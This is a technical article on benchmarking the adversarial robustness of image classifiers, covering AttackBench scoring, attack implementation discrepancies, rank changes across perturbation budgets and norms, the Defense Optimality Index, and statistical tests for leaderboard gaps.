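The figures above are also maximums, because AutoAttack skips images that the model already gets wrong. Judging by the accuracy left after each stage, it used an average of at most about 5,300 passes per test image on Qin and colleagues' model. The average would be lower on a weaker model.

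### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps.

A software wrapper around the model enforces the limit, so nobody has to edit the attack's code. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero for every further query, so the attack keeps running without an error but can make no more progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful change found at any point, because some implementations return their last point even when an earlier one was better.

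AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at up to ten budgets to get a distance for each image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has a budget that fails and a larger one that works, it repeatedly halves the interval between them. The runs share the 2,000 passes, so PGD gets about 100 steps in each.

AttackBench then takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These pooled distances give a robustness curve that lies on or below the curve of every single attack. An attack's optimality on one model measures how close its own curve comes to the pooled one:

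optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) / (c · ε₀ − A*),

where c is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pooled curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the pooled curve between 0 and ε₀. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is the average over the models.

This invented example compares two attacks on five images, with distances in units of 1/255. The model misclassified image 1 before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 80%.

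| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Pooled best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Area under the curve | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Optimality | 76.9% | 84.6% | 100% |

The pooled curve reaches zero at 8, so ε₀ is 8 and c · ε₀ is 6.4. The area under each curve is the average distance, with distances capped at ε₀. Attack A therefore scores (6.4 − 4.4)/(6.4 − 3.8) = 76.9%, and attack B scores (6.4 − 4.2)/(6.4 − 3.8) = 84.6%.

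Suppose a new attack, C, breaks image 5 with a change of only 5 and does no better than A or B on the other images. The pooled curve now reaches zero at 5, so c · ε₀ falls to 4. The pooled area becomes 3.2, and the areas for A and B become 3.4 and 3.6. A now scores 75% and B scores 50%. A and B have swapped places, although their own results haven't changed, because B's advantage on image 4 now lies outside the range that is scored. With thousands of images, a single new result should rarely change the ranking like this, but ε₀ always depends on the one image that is hardest to break.

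Optimality is therefore relative to the pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks. This matters most for the k-WTA network, one of the CIFAR-10 models in AttackBench. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was much stronger against it than AutoAttack's gradient attacks were. An attack could score close to 100% on such a model by matching the best attack in the pool, even if all the attacks in the pool are weak.

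### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The code came from six public libraries and from the attacks' own developers. These attacks had the highest optimality:

| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Optimality on CIFAR-10 | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| ℓ₁ | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD |
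| ℓ₂ | DDN, level with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD with target classes | 97.6% | Auto-PGD with target classes |

The minimum-norm attacks σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN lead under some norms, but Auto-PGD does about as well under others, even though it was designed for a fixed budget. None of the leaders uses a fixed step size. Each scored below 100%, so each missed smaller changes that some other attack found.

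AttackBench also records running times, which do not depend only on the number of passes. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, untargeted Auto-PGD used 1,530 passes per image and took 712 seconds, while a version of PGD from the AdvLib library used 1,990 passes and took 282 seconds. When Cinà and colleagues ran the images one at a time instead of in batches, both attacks took 10.0 seconds. The difference in speed apparently came mostly from how the code handled batches.

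### Auto-PGD at 90.9% and at 26%

Under the ℓ₁ norm on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, had 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the default number of random starting points at each budget, which is five in ART and one in the original code. The extra runs used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached the smaller budgets.

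ART's default of five starts weakens the attack only when combined with AttackBench's limit on passes and its search over budgets. In an ordinary test at a single ε with no limit on passes, five starts should make the attack stronger, so the 26% doesn't mean that ART's code is wrong.

On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the developers' original code had an optimality of 39.1%, compared with 97% for AdvLib's version of the same attack. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

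Implementations also differ in their code. Some versions of FAB and the C&W attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately, using two backward passes when one would be enough, so they get fewer steps when passes are limited. Some implementations also had bugs. DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, crashed in one library when an image's label was outside the range the code expected, and another attack crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every image.

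### DeepSec, an early warning

Researchers had reason to distrust reimplemented attacks well before AttackBench. In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform that put 16 attacks and 13 defences into one code base to compare them on equal terms. Carlini (2019) examined four of its attacks and one of its defences in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* and found a significant flaw in each.

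DeepSec reported that the one-step attack FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. Carlini's own version succeeded on 66% against the same model. For JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by large amounts, DeepSec reported 76%, and the version in the library CleverHans reached 95%. DeepSec also didn't report how much its results varied between runs. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so many of the published differences between attacks could have been due to chance.

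The errors affected the ranking of defences too. DeepSec's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training used a small network, mixed unaltered images into the training, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. DeepSec also generated its attacks on undefended models and reused them against the defences, so it tested transfer, although it described the attacks as white-box.

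DeepSec's comparison of two attacks on adversarial training went wrong because their success rates had different denominators. It reported a success rate of 39% for LLC, a single-step attack, and 16.3% for ILLC, its stronger iterative version. But the evaluation replayed only examples that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore succeeded about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

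Carlini advised anyone who rewrites an attack to check it against existing code, and named CleverHans as a correct source. The check is worth making, but its value depends on the quality of the reference code. In AttackBench, the best implementations of attacks mostly came from AdvLib, Foolbox or the original developers, and seldom from CleverHans or ART.

### Shortened protocols

Running all of AutoAttack on a large network takes a lot of compute, and researchers often shorten it. Wang cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, dropped FAB and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, partly following an earlier team's code. Wang estimates that the resulting scores are about half a point higher than on RobustBench. This difference is small compared with many published gains, but larger than the 0.12-point gap between the top two ImageNet models on the leaderboard.

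Wang's ImageNet results don't fit that estimate. The network trained with MIMIR, which leads RobustBench at 59.68%, scored 58.3% in Wang's test. A shorter, weaker attack shouldn't produce a lower score on the same images, so something else must have differed. The most likely difference is the sample of 5,000 images, since changing the sample can raise or lower a score.

Wang argues that leaving out some steps and one attack doesn't affect comparisons between models in the same paper, because all of them were tested the same way. This holds only if the omitted steps and attack would have found about as many further adversarial examples on each model. Wang's new final stage interferes with gradient attacks, so that assumption is less safe for networks with that stage than for the unmodified ones.

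*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) departed much further from the standard. It measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models, and scored adversarial robustness by combining each model's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD, relative to its clean accuracy. When the measurement was repeated with AutoAttack, the average score fell from 0.20 to 0.04. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.64, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

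The scores for groups of models show what the weaker protocol missed:

| Group of models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training, 600 epochs | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Ordinary networks with a long training schedule seem almost as robust as adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but have practically no robustness under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, which shouldn't happen if only the strength of the attack had changed. The two protocols probably also used different perturbation budgets, so the correlation of 0.64 reflects more than weak attacks.

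Hesse and colleagues call the correlation "fairly high" and report that almost none of their conclusions would change. Those conclusions mostly concern group averages and relations between properties, which can hold even when many models change rank. They also chose the weaker attacks deliberately, because AutoAttack brings the scores of nearly all ordinary models close to zero and leaves little to compare. Some of the rank changes are therefore harmless, since they involve models whose AutoAttack scores barely differ. But anyone using the scores from the weaker attacks to pick a robust model could be badly misled.

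### Why authors tune their own method more

Researchers who propose an attack know which of its settings matter, and they usually try many before they publish. They have little reason to spend weeks improving a rival's attack, since every improvement makes their own contribution look smaller. Running the rival's attack with its default settings is quick and easy to justify. Developers of defences have a similar conflict of interest when they attack their own models, because a better attack lowers the defence's score.

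Uneven tuning can make one of two equally good attacks look stronger. Suppose a model's accuracy under an attack varies with the attack's settings, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten randomly chosen settings would then lower accuracy by about 1.5 points more, on average, than a single random setting. A team that tries ten settings for its own attack and one for its rival's would report that difference as progress. In the MNIST challenge, for example, plain PGD matched much newer attacks after careful tuning and many restarts.

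Baseline defences have the same problem. Under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 model scored 44.54% and an LLR network scored 51.13%, a lead of 6.59 points. But when Qin and colleagues trained their own network with Mądry and colleagues' method, it scored 48.79%, an improvement they credit mostly to a better learning-rate schedule. This cut LLR's lead to 2.34 points, so nearly two-thirds of the original lead was not due to LLR. Retraining baselines has limits, though, as they couldn't get competitive results from TRADES on ImageNet and left it out.

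One remedy is to give the rival attack the advantage. Croce and Hein compared untuned Auto-PGD with the best of six versions of PGD on each model. Auto-PGD led with the cross-entropy loss, and it also left lower accuracy on 37 of the 43 models with the margin loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. AttackBench instead runs nearly all attacks with their default settings, which treats them alike but favours those whose defaults suit its models and its limit on passes.

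### Equal budgets and attackers who can spend more

A limit on computation keeps researchers from improving an attack's rank by using more hardware. It is the right rule for finding out which attack makes the best use of a given number of passes, but it handicaps attacks that need long runs. Most implementations of the C&W attack take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the whole run several times to find the right weight for the size of the change. Cinà and colleagues limited that search to 2,000 passes. Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the attack then ranked among the worst, with an optimality of 62.5%, but the result doesn't show how it would have performed with its usual computation.

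The best attack for a short run may not be the best for a long one. In Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD set to run for more steps raised the loss more slowly at first but eventually reached a higher value, because it spent longer exploring. Such a crossover can be seen in a plot of accuracy against computation but not in a single score at 2,000 passes. Gowal and colleagues drew such a plot for MultiTargeted on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, varying both the steps and the restarts.

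Ranking defences requires a different rule, because a white-box attacker has no reason to stop at 2,000 passes or at the end of AutoAttack. Going far beyond AutoAttack's computation barely lowered the accuracy of Qin and colleagues' model, but 30 restarts of Square Attack cut the k-WTA network's accuracy by more than half. Stopping at the same number of passes for both models therefore overestimates k-WTA's robustness far more than the other model's. It is safer to attack each model until neither more computation nor other settings lower its score, and to publish how much computation that took.

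## Do rankings survive a change of threat model?

A model's score applies to only one norm and one budget, even if no attack can lower it further. In this invented example, changing the budget reverses the ranking of two models. Both classify five images correctly before any attack, and the table gives the smallest ℓ∞ change to each image that fools each model, in units of 1/255.

| Image | Model A | Model B | Larger of the two |
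|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 6.0 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

At a budget of 4/255, A withstands the attack on four of the five images and B on three, so A leads 80% to 60%. At 8/255, A withstands it on only one image while B still withstands it on three, so B leads 60% to 20%. The robustness curves meet at 5/255, and B is ahead from 6/255 until both reach zero.

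### Crossings in real models

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the whole curve instead of reporting one point. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, drew such curves for 15 attacks and 16 defences, with eight defences for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Two of the 16 were ordinary networks, included for comparison. The attacks were targeted and untargeted, used the ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ norms, and ranged from having full access to the model to seeing only the predicted label. A second set of curves plotted accuracy against the number of iterations or queries.

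On CIFAR-10, a TRADES model was more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained one at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). TRADES also led at the usual budget of 8/255, which is well below both, so the reversal would not have affected a leaderboard that uses the usual budget.

Changing the attacker's access had a larger effect. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, ranked fourth of eight against a 20-step white-box attack (23.5%) but first against a query attack (79.7%). Under one transfer attack, the undefended network outscored TRADES, 73.3% to 70.5%.

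Croce and colleagues criticise the benchmark for leaving out some of the best defences and attacks of the time, and for sometimes measuring higher robustness than the original papers reported. According to Dong, Fu and colleagues' appendix, BIM and MIM, two of the iterative white-box attacks used to produce the budget curves, took only 20 steps at each budget. Stronger attacks could change where the curves cross.

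Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found crossings at budgets that papers commonly use. They attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. KW is a training method designed to make robustness provable, and MMR pushes the decision boundaries away from the training images. These are the robust accuracies:

| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | KW | MMR with adversarial training | MMR for several norms |
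|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. It is last by only one point, but its fall from 5 points ahead of KW to 19 points behind is large.

Testing a few more budgets doesn't guarantee that the ranking holds between them. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. In their construction, as the budget grows, the first classifier stops being robust on one share of the data, then the second on two shares, then the first on two more, and so on, so the lead changes each time. They also checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three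 leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at only one budget.

### Thirty defences under four norms

*Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, is the largest of these comparisons. It measured curves for 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences under the ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Its seven minimum-norm attacks included a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks the permitted region after a success and widens it after a failure. The attacks could target each of nine wrong classes, and most could restart from five random points. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries (forward and backward passes).

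Running the whole pool on every new model would be expensive, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller ensembles with a greedy procedure:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100.
3. For each, divide the gain in average optimality (AttackBench's measure of closeness to the pooled best) by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until the query budget runs out or nothing helps.

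For example, if 200 queries for one attack would raise optimality by 30 points and 1,000 queries for another would raise it by 80, the 200 queries are assigned first, because they add 0.15 points per query instead of 0.08. This procedure is quick but doesn't always find the best division. It also produces ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later. In the 4,000-query ensemble for ℓ∞, 3,200 queries go to the new version of Auto-PGD and 800 to the FMN attack.

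Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles using 17 of the defences and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The table, counted from their results, gives the number of those 13 defences on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet respectively, the reference budgets are 8/255 and 4/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 and 3 for ℓ₂, and 12 and 40 for ℓ₁.

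| Norm and comparison | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁, whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ₂, whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ∞, whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ₁, reference budget | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ₂, reference budget | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞, reference budget | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ensembles did best under ℓ₂. With 12,000 queries, they reduced accuracy at the reference budget by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack, and one ImageNet model's accuracy was 15.5% under the ensembles, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was the stronger test at the reference budget for eight of the 13 defences, though the average difference was only 0.2 points. AutoAttack concentrates on that budget, while the ensembles cover the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles, which contain no black-box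 attack, can misjudge models with masked gradients.

### How far the ranks moved

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of the ten budgets. As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under ℓ₂, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞.

These results seem hard to reconcile with another of their findings. They show two ImageNet models whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the reference budget of 4/255, and call this the single such case they observed. At 4/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' model ranks first with 53.9%, and Chen and Lee's ranks sixth with 45.2%. If Chen and Lee's model overtakes the leader at a larger budget, each of the four models between them must also have changed places with at least one of the two, because no model can be below the old leader and above Chen and Lee's once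 those two have swapped. So there must be at least four more crossings beyond 4/255, unless "single" refers to something narrower, such as pairs that change order only once. The rank changes also include crossings below 4/255.

However, ranks can exaggerate small differences. The top three ImageNet models are within 0.9 points of each other at 4/255, so a slight difference in slope can reorder them.

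Two models on CIFAR-10 also swap ranks under ℓ₂, despite a much larger gap between them at the reference budget of 0.5. At that budget, a model trained on images from a diffusion model has 71.1% robust accuracy, while a model by Maini and colleagues, trained against attacks in three norms, has 58.9%. At larger budgets, Maini and colleagues' model has the higher robust accuracy.

### The Defense Optimality Index

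To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model achieves on each image. The robustness curve of these distances is the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier,

with both areas running from zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero.

In the invented example, the last column of the table gives the frontier. The area under each curve equals the average distance, so A scores 6.0/9.6 = 62.5% and B scores 8.2/9.6 = 85.4%.

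DOI divides each model's average smallest distance by the same number, the frontier's average, so it ranks models in the same order as the average distances do. Adding a model to the pool can therefore lower the other models' scores but cannot change their order. For example, adding a model C with a distance of 20 on image 1 and zero on the rest raises the frontier's average to 12.6 and lowers A's score to 47.6% and B's to 65.1%. With AttackBench's optimality score, by contrast, adding an attack can make two existing attacks swap places. A stronger attack can still reorder the models in a DOI ranking because it changes the distances themselves. Six of the eight rankings (four norms on two datasets) had the same order with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

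Averaging the distances gives equal weight to every budget up to the frontier's end, which is 14/255 in the example. If an application's attackers cannot exceed 4/255, B's resistance at 10/255 is irrelevant. Computing the areas only up to 4/255 gives A a score of 3.8/4 = 95% and B a score of 3.4/4 = 85%, which reverses their order. A few images with very large distances can also raise a model's average considerably.

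The choice also affects how the real models rank. Maini and colleagues' model has an ℓ₂ DOI of 60.4%, slightly above the 59.5% of the model that beats it by 12.2 points at the reference budget. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' model ranks first at 4/255 but fourth by DOI. The DOI removes the need to pick one budget, but for a user who cares about particular budgets, the curve at those budgets is more informative.

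### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

A made-up example can show why the choice of norm matters. For a picture with two pixels, x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.20, one classifier has the margin 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.75 and a second has the margin 4x₁ − 1.65. Both margins equal 0.35.

Under ℓ∞, an attacker can change both pixels at once. The first classifier's margin falls by 5 for each unit of change, so a change of 0.35/5 = 0.07 brings it to zero. The second classifier uses only one pixel, so its margin falls by 4 per unit and the attacker needs a change of 0.35/4 = 0.0875. Under ℓ₁, changes to different pixels add up, so the attacker puts the whole change into the most influential pixel. The change needed is 0.35/3 ≈ 0.117 for the first classifier and 0.35/4 = 0.0875 for the second. The second classifier is therefore more robust under ℓ∞, and the first under ℓ₁.

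An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can slightly change all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, while an ℓ₁ attack with a budget of 12 can change 12 of them across their full range, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Training a network against one kind of change exposes it to few examples of the other. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same small architecture against different norms. The last column counts only images on which a network withstood attacks in all three norms.

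| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | ℓ₁, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| ℓ₂ | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| ℓ₁ | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| The worst of the three (MAX) | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Each single-norm network scores highest under the norm it was trained against. MAX scores highest when a model must withstand all three norms, though it doesn't lead under any one of them. Scores within a row are not comparable, because the budget for each norm is set by a separate convention. For example, the first network's scores of 59.7% under ℓ₂ and 48.1% under ℓ∞ don't show that it resists ℓ₂ changes better than ℓ∞ changes.

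Croce and Hein also tested a much larger network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 65.6% under ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% under ℓ₁ attacks. Three more passes through the training data, alternating between ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ attacks, raised the ℓ₁ score to 58.3% and lowered the ℓ∞ score by 11.3 points, but an ℓ∞ leaderboard would show only the loss.

Scionis and colleagues' DOI rankings for the 20 CIFAR-10 defences have the same pattern:

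| Defence | Trained against | ℓ₀ rank | ℓ₁ rank | ℓ₂ rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | ℓ₀ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | ℓ₂ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The ImageNet rankings vary less between norms. All ten models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and three by Singh and colleagues are in the top five under every norm. Architecture may partly explain how well robustness carries over to other norms. In Croce and Hein's tests, a convolutional network and a transformer, both trained by Bai and colleagues, had similar scores under ℓ∞ (36.7% and 35.6%) but very different ones under ℓ₂ (15.6% and 40.1%).

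In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison beyond norms to colour changes, small spatial distortions and other attacks. They tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. For every attack, they divided a model's accuracy by that of the best model trained for it, then reported the average and the lowest of these ratios. By this method, the ℓ∞ network in Croce and Hein's table has ratios of 100%, 87% and 11%. Their average, 66%, hides the network's near-total failure under ℓ₁. Dai and colleagues found progress in average robustness among the 16 models, but every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

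### Why leaderboards keep 8/255 and 0.031 apart

Some CIFAR-10 papers use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Ordinary image files store only whole intensity levels, so an attacker who has to save the altered picture as one can change each pixel value by up to seven levels under the smaller budget and eight under the larger. Standard attacks work with fractions of a level, so for them the budgets differ by only about a tenth of a level.

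Even the small difference between perturbation budgets of 0.031 and 8/255 (about 0.0314) can affect a close ranking. In Dong, Fu and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 48.3% at 8/255, or about 4.9 points for each 1/255 of budget, and TRADES lost about 3.5 points for each 1/255. If accuracy falls at a similar rate near 8/255, testing at 0.031 instead adds roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points. The main CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench lists a model tested at 0.031 with 59.64%, directly above Carmon and colleagues' model, tested at 8/255 with 59.53%. The 0.11-point lead is smaller than the likely advantage from the easier test. RobustBench notes the different budget beside the entry, and the AutoAttack project page marks such models with a star.

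### One budget or the whole curve

A fixed budget gives developers a shared target. Croce and colleagues argue that a benchmark should test models under the threat model they were trained for. Dong, Fu and colleagues' comparison at 8/255 included a model trained for 2/255, so that model's low score partly reflects the mismatch between the two budgets. A single budget also lets evaluators use all their computation on attacks at that budget, which helps explain why AutoAttack still did well at the ℓ∞ reference budgets.

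But a shared budget may not suit a given application. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong and easy to detect. Being easy to detect only partly counts against this budget, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it too.

The data limit which budgets make sense. Risse and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes, in a sample of 10,000, were 0.27 apart under ℓ∞. An image halfway between them is within 0.135 of both, so no classifier can be fully robust at that budget or above. The usual 8/255 is far below this limit, but the 0.15 at which adversarial training overtook TRADES is above it. For German traffic signs the smallest distance is 0.07, which puts the limit at 0.035, only slightly above 8/255. For MNIST it is 0.88, which puts the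 limit at 0.44, so a budget of 0.3 is reasonable.

A curve can also expose training that is too closely fitted to one budget. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of two models change slope near the budget used in training, and suggest that the training may have moved the decision boundaries just past that budget. Such a model would do well on a leaderboard with the same budget but lose accuracy quickly beyond it.

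Curves take more computation, but a partial curve can be enough to reject a weak model. Scionis and colleagues compare a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries with an established model's curve after 12,000. They reject the candidate if its curve is already lower everywhere, because more queries can only lower it further. This assumes the established model's measured curve is accurate, since a better attack might lower that curve too.

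Testing a few budgets is a compromise that takes less computation. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In Risse and colleagues' comparison, testing three of these budgets was enough to show that adversarial training loses its lead over KW somewhere between 1/255 and 4/255.

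## When is a gap between two leaderboard entries real?

Even when two models are tested with the same attacks, budget and images, one can score higher for reasons that have little to do with its defence. The test images may happen to favour it, the attacks may have missed more adversarial examples on it than on the other model, or its developers may have trained a larger network on more data.

### Sampling error

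A test set is a sample of the images a model might meet. If a model withstands attack on a share p of n images, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For an accuracy of 60% on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.49 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about one point either way. On 1,000 images, the number that Croce and Hein used for ImageNet, the standard error is 1.55 points and the interval extends about three points either way. These intervals matter for predicting how a model would do on new images of the same kind, but counting correct answers is enough to find out which model did better on the images tested.

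Papers often report only the variation between repeated runs on the same images, which leaves out the error from sampling those images. Croce and Hein give a score of 9.92% for one randomised defence, JEM-10, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points over five runs. The standard error from sampling 10,000 images is 0.30 points, ten times as large. *ARMOR++* (2026), which tests attacks on deepfake detectors, runs each attack with three random seeds and takes the majority result for each image. It bases the interval on the number of images (713 in one dataset), not on three times that number, and reports the variation between seeds separately.

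### Paired tests

Leaderboard models are tested on the same images, and on many of those images both models are right or both are wrong. A paired test uses only the images on which the models disagree. If two scores near 60% came instead from separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.69 percentage points, and a lead would have to exceed roughly 1.4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

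Here are two invented cases. In both, model A scores 60.0% and model B scores 59.4%.

| Result under attack | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 5,800 | 4,800 |
| Only A correct | 200 | 1,200 |
| Only B correct | 140 | 1,140 |
| Both wrong | 3,860 | 2,860 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.18 points | 0.48 points |

If A and B were equally robust, the disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split with

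(b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The similar models give 60²/340 = 10.6, which would occur about once in 900 tries. The dissimilar models give 60²/2,340 = 1.5, which is unremarkable. The same lead of 60 images is therefore convincing in one case and not in the other, and the two percentages on a leaderboard don't show which case applies. Someone has to run both models and compare the results image by image.

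By the same formula, a lead of d images is significant only if the models disagree on fewer than d²/3.84 images. The top two ImageNet models on RobustBench are 0.12 points apart, which is six images in a sample of 5,000. That lead would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than ten images, which is implausible for two separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the leader is 61 images ahead of the second model, so the limit is 969 disagreements. These two may well disagree on fewer images than that, because the second model is the leader with the MeanSparse component added.

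Comparing many models produces false alarms. The 98 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 table form 4,753 pairs. If all were equally robust, about 238 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* ran 21 tests, so it required a p-value below 0.24% in each.

### When a proof settles the order

A paired test treats every image that survived the attack as robust. If the attack missed more adversarial examples on one model than on the other, the test can find a highly significant difference in the wrong direction, no matter how many images are used.

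Certified accuracy does help, because it is a lower bound. For any model,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ lowest accuracy under any attack.

A model's robust accuracy on the test images lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under any attack. Model A is therefore certain to be more robust than model B on those images if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under some attack. If the two models' intervals overlap, these bounds don't determine which is more robust.

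Huan Zhang and colleagues' MNIST model from 2020 has a certified accuracy of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures, a range of 64 images. The other eight MNIST models in Croce and Hein's re-evaluation all scored 92.83% or lower under AutoAttack. No future attack can place any of them above Zhang and colleagues' model on this test set, because its certified accuracy is fixed and their scores can only fall. In the originally published scores, Atzmon and colleagues' model was ahead of Zhang and colleagues' model, 97.35% to 96.38%.

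The guaranteed lead over the runner-up is 0.49 points, or 49 images. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points, so 49 images would not be enough to show that the lead would hold on a new sample of digits.

A certificate is also easier to refute than a score. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that a single adversarial example within the certified distance disproves a certificate, while a robust accuracy of 60% already allows for failures.

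### How the proofs work

An exact verifier searches for the lowest margin anywhere in the permitted region. If that margin is positive, no attack can succeed. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). When every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and its lowest margin is easy to compute. The verifier starts with a rough bound on the margin and, if that doesn't settle the question, splits the problem into two cases, with a chosen unit on in one and off in the other. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example. The number of cases can double with each split, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

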